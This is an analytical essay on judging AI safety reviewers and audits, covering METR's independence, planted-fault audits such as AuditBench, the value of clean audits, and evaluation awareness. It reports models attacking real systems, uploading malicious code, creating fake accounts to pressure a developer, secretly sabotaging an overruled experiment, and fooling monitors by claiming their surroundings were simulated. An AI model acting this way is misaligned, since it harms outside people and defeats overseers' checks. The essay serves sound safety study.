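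There may still be a good reason for the redactions. If the details would help competitors build more powerful models sooner, publishing them could increase the risk METR was trying to measure. One compromise would be to let a second group of critics see the same evidence under the same restrictions, then publish whether they reached the same conclusion.

### How independent is METR?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that leading AI companies give teams of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared this with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR could not play that role because Anthropic could end its access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

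Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR accepts free use of AI models from the companies it reviews, which Gyges considers a form of payment.

METR addresses conflicts of interest partly through rules. It is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations, and it says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of leading ones. It says it does make significant use of free model access for its evaluations, research and engineering. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure is useful, but it doesn't remove a conflict. Readers who know that a reviewer has friends at the company still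 don't know how much harsher the review would otherwise have been.

Reviewers' dependence on access is probably harder to fix than their free use of models. METR could pay for models if it raised enough money, but it can't buy access to a company's private records. A reviewer who expects to need the company's cooperation again has a reason to be tactful. METR said in its February review that it wanted companies to lose their general right of veto and be limited to redacting sensitive information. That would protect a finished review, but the company could still decline the next one. A law requiring access would address the problem more directly.

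Gyges also argues that METR is too small, with about 35 employees to watch a company that has thousands. A small team can still detect careless habits, provided the company doesn't choose which decisions the team examines, but it will usually miss a single well-hidden failure. If 1% of 10,000 decisions are unsafe, a team that examines 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one unsafe decision. If only one of the 10,000 is unsafe, the chance of finding it is 3%.

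In its pilot review, METR also had to assume that Anthropic was answering many questions in good faith. METR said at the time that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review, and that verifying such answers would become more important.

### Letting others check the critic

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they could form their own opinion of what the evidence meant. They could also tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly, something they can't do from a verdict alone.

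Cotra doubts that checking companies' safety cases is currently the most useful work for evaluators. Most of the claims are too imprecise to verify, and Cotra says that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra would prefer investigators to form their own hypotheses and look for evidence, as scientists do. METR has started to do more of this. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, describes a pilot study of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

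Critics who choose their own questions are also more likely to notice what a developer left out. In February METR agreed that if all eight of Anthropic's pathways were low-risk, the overall risk of sabotage was low. That inference could be wrong if there is a ninth pathway that neither organisation thought of. METR did notice that Anthropic had dropped an assumption it had made in its pilot report, that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale. Without this assumption, the argument about sabotage at other developers would be much weaker. But a missing assumption is easier to notice when an earlier report contains it than when nobody has written it down.

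METR and Anthropic may share many assumptions, since their staff know one another and work on the same problems. It would help to add critics who start from different views, including people who think the danger is exaggerated. The forecasters who spent weeks debating AI risk with their opponents barely changed their minds, but each side could find weak points that the other might have missed.

Nobody has scored METR's reviews, so we don't know how good it is at finding faults. In all four of its 2026 reviews, METR agreed that the overall risk was low or very low. A reviewer who always approved would have done the same, and so might a strict one if the risk really was low. If a strict reviewer would agree 80% of the time and the four cases are independent, four agreements are about 2.4 times as likely from a reviewer who always approves. But METR also called Anthropic's evidence inadequate,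 which is probably stronger evidence that it is strict, because a reviewer who wanted to please the company would be unlikely to publish that.

METR's more specific statements are easier to score. In February it predicted that Opus 4.6 could probably evade monitoring at times even without writing out its reasoning, because preliminary tests suggested that Opus 4.5 could. Someone could check this by testing Opus 4.6. A collection of such predictions would give METR a track record, at least on questions about what models can do.

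Two groups could also review the same report separately and compare the faults they find. Suppose one group finds 12 and the other finds 10, with six in common. The second group found half of the first group's faults. If it also found about half of all the faults, its 10 imply a total of about 20. Together the groups found 16 different faults, so both missed about four. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The method assumes that the groups search independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If both groups overlook the same kinds of fault, the true number will be higher than the estimate.

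A more direct test would be to put deliberate errors into a draft report and count how many the reviewers catch. METR made a similar recommendation to Anthropic in February, when it suggested trying to defeat the company's systems for monitoring its models and reviewing their code. Anthropic and METR could agree to plant errors in a draft risk report, as long as someone kept a list of the errors and removed them before publication.

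## Testing the tests for deceptive alignment with planted answers

Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). How reassuring this is depends on how often their tests would have caught a model that did sabotage the research.

Researchers can check how good a test is by trying it on a model whose faults they already know. They train the model to have a particular hidden aim, then give it to auditors who don't know what the aim is. Researchers call this a model organism, by analogy with laboratory mice. Planted aims serve the same purpose in audits as seed questions do in judging human experts. They provide ground truth about the test, because the auditors either find the aim or don't. Anyone who uses the results to judge a model that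 a developer wants to release still has to assume that the test works about as well on aims that nobody planted, because there is no ground truth for that model.

### Audits of models with known faults

In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game of this kind at Anthropic on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to be subtly misaligned. Anthropic reports that human investigators identified the concerning behaviour and traced its cause with only some of the methods the company had by April 2026. The company has since run several more exercises, some with automated auditors.

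| Models with a planted fault | Faults found | Result for comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5, trained to be subtly misaligned | 1 of 1 | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, instructed to behave oddly in ten ways | 7 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4, misaligned by realistic training | 4 of 4 | Milder problems in all 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to undermine Anthropic but not to hide it | 3 of 3 | Neither of 2 flagged |
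| A model that misbehaves only in unusual circumstances | 0 of 1 | Not given |

The middle column adds up to 15 out of 19, or 79%, but that isn't the detection rate of any particular audit, because the methods and models changed between exercises. The individual exercises are too small to give precise rates. Finding three faults out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and clearing two harmless models out of two is compatible with a false-alarm rate (the share of fault-free models that the audit flags) as high as 78%. The milder problems in the four Sonnet 4 comparison models weren't clearly false alarms, because Anthropic's training had in fact caused some bad behaviour in those models.

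The newest exercise is the most worrying. The planted fault made the model introduce errors into code, but only in circumstances that the audit never reproduced, and the auditors found nothing. Anthropic replies that its separate monitoring system detects the behaviour, and that the circumstances didn't occur in its own use of its models at the time. Both points are fair, but Anthropic would have to notice when its use of the model changed, and this sort of gap usually goes unnoticed until someone tests for it with a planted fault.

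*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of planted answers. It contains 56 versions of an openly available language model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The models were also trained not to admit to these behaviours. An automated investigator, itself a language model, questioned each version and wrote down ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right.

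The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the models. The most useful extra tool, which used another language model to write many varied prompts for the investigator, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined a model's internal activity helped less, and one, meant to push the model towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

How often each fault was found also depended on the investigator's tools. An investigator with only the chat found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and excessive deference to users in 17. Adding summaries from Petri, an automated tool that holds long simulated conversations with a model, lowered the first figure to 37 and raised the second to 41. An average detection rate can therefore hide a fault that the audit nearly always misses.

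Some tools produced good evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately but didn't help the investigator. It used them too little, couldn't separate the useful output from the noise, or failed to turn that output into the right guess. So a developer needs to test its whole audit even if it has already checked each part.

All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the investigator knew it was looking for one, so the success rates of 35.5% and 58.0% aren't quite the detection rates that matter for a release decision. The investigator would have produced ten guesses even for an honest model. A real auditor has to decide whether there is anything to find, and these rates don't measure how often an auditor would wrongly decide that there is.

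### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that 5% of models like the one being tested have a hidden aim, that the audit detects 80% of those, and that it wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 have a hidden aim, and 10 of these pass. 855 of the other 950 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 10 in 865 chance, or about 1.2%, of having a hidden aim.

Now suppose the audit detects only 30%. Then 35 of the 50 pass, and the chance for a model that passes is 35 in 890, or about 3.9%. The auditors would write the same report in both cases. In general, if p is the probability before the audit, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability after a clean result is

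p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table applies this to several detection rates, including three from AuditBench. It uses the invented 5% and 10% throughout and counts a correct guess as a detection, which is generous.

| Detection rate | Where it comes from | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 86.6% | AuditBench, best tool, easiest group of models | 0.8% |
| 80% | Invented | 1.2% |
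| 58.0% | AuditBench, best tool, all models | 2.4% |
| 35.5% | AuditBench, chat only, all models | 3.6% |
| 30% | Invented | 3.9% |
| 10% | Same as the false-alarm rate | 5.0% |

The false-alarm rate has little effect on the chance that a model that passes the audit has a hidden aim. If the audit wrongly flagged 1% of honest models instead of 10%, that chance would fall only from 1.2% to about 1.1%. The false-alarm rate matters much more when a model fails. With an 80% detection rate, a model that fails has about a 30% chance of having a hidden aim if the false-alarm rate is 10%, and about an 81% chance if it is 1%. A developer should therefore focus on the detection rate when deciding how much reassurance to take from a pass, and ask about false alarms after a failure.

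Someone who doesn't know the detection rate can use an average. If 80% and 30% seem equally likely, the average is 55%, and a clean audit lowers the probability to about 2.6%.

Repeating the same kind of audit can reduce the probability that a model has a hidden aim only so far. Suppose a fifth of the models with hidden aims, or 10 of the 1,000, can recognise every test of this kind and will always pass. Even if the audits caught all the others and never produced a false alarm, 960 models would keep passing, and 10 of those would have hidden aims. No number of clean audits could therefore lower the probability below about 1%.

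### Do planted aims resemble natural ones?

AuditBench provides some evidence against the assumption behind everything so far, that auditors would find a natural hidden aim about as often as a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training some models on documents describing it and others on example conversations. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on the models trained on documents. Its advantage was modest on the models trained on conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had the stronger training against confessing. Some tools that helped with the easier models made the investigator worse at auditing the harder ones. If a detection rate doesn't hold from one way of planting a behaviour to another, it is unlikely to hold for aims that arose by accident.

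There are reasons to expect natural aims to be harder to find than planted ones. Researchers usually plant a behaviour with a short burst of training at the end, which may leave traces that an aim acquired gradually would not. They can also plant only the faults they think of. And as Anthropic points out, developers penalise bad behaviour they see during training, so any misaligned habit that survives is more likely to be hard to notice. But by Anthropic's account, the Haiku 3.5 exercise was its only major one in which researchers made extensive efforts to make the fault hard to discover.

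There are also reasons to expect natural aims to be easier to find than planted ones. A person who plants a fault can design it around the audit's known weaknesses, while a fault that arises by accident may show up in many situations. Anthropic thinks the most dangerous kind of fault, in which a model pursues the same bad aim in nearly everything it does, is likely to be easier to find because the model has so many chances to reveal it. The four Sonnet 4 models are the best evidence for this view, because their misalignment came from realistic variants of Anthropic's ordinary training and the auditors found it in all four. However, Anthropic says it has limited confidence that results from Sonnet 4 apply to the newer Mythos Preview, because Mythos Preview is so much more capable.

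If auditors miss a planted aim, we know that the audit can miss faults of that kind. Finding the aim is only weak evidence that the audit would catch faults nobody has imagined.

### Models that recognise a test

A planted fault can also mislead because the altered model may behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, while a deceptively aligned model would behave differently. If audits flagged deceptively aligned models only 5% of the time, but flagged honest models 10% of the time because of clumsy mistakes, a clean audit would raise the probability of hidden aims from a prior of 5% to 5.3%.

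Models often recognise tests. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. It did so most often in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of AI, such as those where a model might resist being shut down. The post *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes tests by the evaluator Apollo in which Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots".

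A figure such as 29% doesn't measure how much awareness changed the model's behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs overall, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 29% of runs, it misbehaves in 1.4% of the others, so the test understates its misbehaviour only slightly. But models don't write down everything they notice. If the model really suspected a test in 90% of runs, it would misbehave in 10% of the others. In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

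Anthropic tried to measure the effect on Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test and repeating the behavioural tests. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This evidence is useful because it comes from measuring behaviour rather than counting remarks. Its main weakness is that nobody had shown the technique would expose this model's hidden aims if it had any. Anthropic also didn't use the technique in its most realistic tests. Researchers could use a planted answer here too, by trying the technique on a model known to misbehave only when it thinks no one is testing it.

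Models sometimes misbehave even when they suspect they are being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory where each model had objected to an experiment and been overruled. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It said that it might be in a test in 12 runs, and sabotaged the experiment in seven of those and four of the other eight. That is too few runs to show whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour. Muse Spark also took covert actions in the tests it had recognised.

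One explanation is that a model may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is testing its character, but worse if it thinks only that its surroundings are simulated, because nobody seems likely to get hurt. The first suspicion makes a test too favourable and the second makes it too harsh, so researchers need to measure them separately.

Training may not easily remove a model's awareness that it is being tested. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which this awareness increased even though, before the main stage of training, researchers had thrown out every example that showed it.

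### Unplanned checks in 2026

Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and these incidents provided answers that nobody had planted. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it.

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a model on a security exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and had no permitted solution. The models recklessly pursued the task they had been given and made no attempt to hide what they did, and as far as anyone knows they weren't deceptively aligned. The incidents therefore show that an audit can miss a serious fault that a model isn't hiding, but they don't provide a detection rate for hidden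 aims.

Results from Anthropic's monitors allow a rough comparison between planted and natural cases. In April, one monitor flagged every transcript in a set invented to show scheming or other dangerous behaviour, and five of seven real transcripts that people had picked out as reckless or a security risk. When Anthropic later ran a newer monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions and would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about 50% of them. The monitors and settings differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a high score on invented transcripts may not carry over to real ones.

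Anthropic's first search for incidents missed one. It identified about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access, and found three incidents among them. The transcripts containing the fourth, a January incident that came to light in August, were not in that set. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found all four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but the people who designed the second search already knew about the four. Hiding a few invented incidents among the transcripts, without telling the designers, would have been a fairer test.

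Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July it said that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said.

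The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a separate incident in July. AISI had run one security challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of those ten, out of the 43 runs it took part in. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer to accept it.

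Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case in a simulation. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 pieces of evidence. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

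This matters for audits because asking a model questions is much quicker than watching it work for hours. An auditor who had only interviewed Mythos 5 would have heard the right answers. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would do harm.

### Better training or better test-taking?

Newer Claude models do better in simulations of these incidents. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The table shows how often each model did serious harm in simulated security exercises. Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outside system. AISI's figures cover the last stage of an attack, when the model tries to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

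| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The large gap between the columns shows how much these rates depend on the scenario and on what counts as harm. Anthropic warns that its own rates are probably too high because its automated auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour.

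In its September report, Anthropic hypothesised that changes in training caused the improvement. It had rated models from 1 (best) to 10 on how far they twist evidence to justify what they are doing. Opus 5's average fell from about 4.4 early in one stage of training to about 1.7 at the end. In a separate experiment, adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced the problem in scenarios that the model hadn't trained on. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for what Mythos 5 did.

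Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the newer models were also much more likely to realise they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The newer Claude models gave that answer much more often.

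These two positions are closer than they sound, since Anthropic offers a hypothesis and AISI says its own data can't confirm one. Anthropic's ratings don't settle the matter, because they also come from simulations. If training taught Opus 5 to recognise tests, its rating would improve even with no change in its behaviour outside tests.

But test awareness would have to be extremely common to explain the whole improvement. Suppose a newer model never attacks when it suspects an alignment test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did, in about 60% of runs. It would have to suspect a test in more than 98% of runs to match Opus 5's overall attack rate of 1%, and in 99.5% to match Mythos 5.1's. That is possible, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, but it seems more likely that training also reduced the attacks. Researchers could investigate this by suppressing the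 newer models' awareness, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and repeating the same scenarios.

### Anecdotes and controls

Some researchers think much of the evidence about AI scheming, where a model pursues hidden aims through deception, is too weak to support the conclusions people draw from it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that researchers in both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, used too few controls and were too quick to see human motives in what they observed. The psychologist Herbert Terrace undermined the claims of the best-known ape project of the time when he studied recordings of the chimpanzee Nim and concluded that Nim had mostly been responding to his teachers' prompts.

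The criticism has some force against case studies that begin with a search for bad behaviour. Suppose a harmless model does something that looks like sabotage once in 100 runs, through confusion or bad luck. Researchers who read 500 transcripts will almost certainly find at least one example, and it may look very convincing on its own. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately looked for interesting failures, adjusted the scenarios to the models they were studying and can't use the results to rank models. They then ran the sabotage scenario 20 times with each model, and 11 cases out of 20 for Gemini is far too many to be an accident. However, they had developed that scenario partly by trying it on Gemini.

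A single case can be enough to settle some claims. If a developer says that its model would never sabotage an experiment, one well-documented example refutes it. Engineers also learn from individual accidents without knowing how often they happen. But a single case can't show how likely a model is to do the same thing elsewhere, which a risk assessment has to estimate.

Another reply is that some newer work does have controls. For instance, Anthropic replayed an incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In the unchanged replay, the model acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real hardly changed the rate, which was 67%. Adding a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were only reading. A direct note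 from the operator lowered it to zero. Because only one thing changed each time, this is good evidence that the model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission.

Motives are harder to establish. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 used "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured conclusions that let it finish its task. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the developer was real, and all 15 supported the answer that the developer was simulated. A model that was simply bad at reasoning should also have made some invalid arguments that the developer was real. Mythos 5 also made more of the listed arguments than less capable Claude models did. This reasoning is plausible, but the researchers say their evidence about the cause is indirect and that they relied heavily on the models' own words.

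Planted answers avoid the problem of motive, since the auditors only have to say which models have been altered and how. The trial still needs controls, so a good one might use 30 altered models and 30 unaltered ones, with auditors who don't know which are which or how many there are of each. If the auditors found 24 of the 30 altered models, the detection rate would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. If the planted aims were also like natural ones, a clean audit would then leave a 0.3% to 2% chance of a hidden aim, given the same 5% starting probability and 10% false alarm rate.
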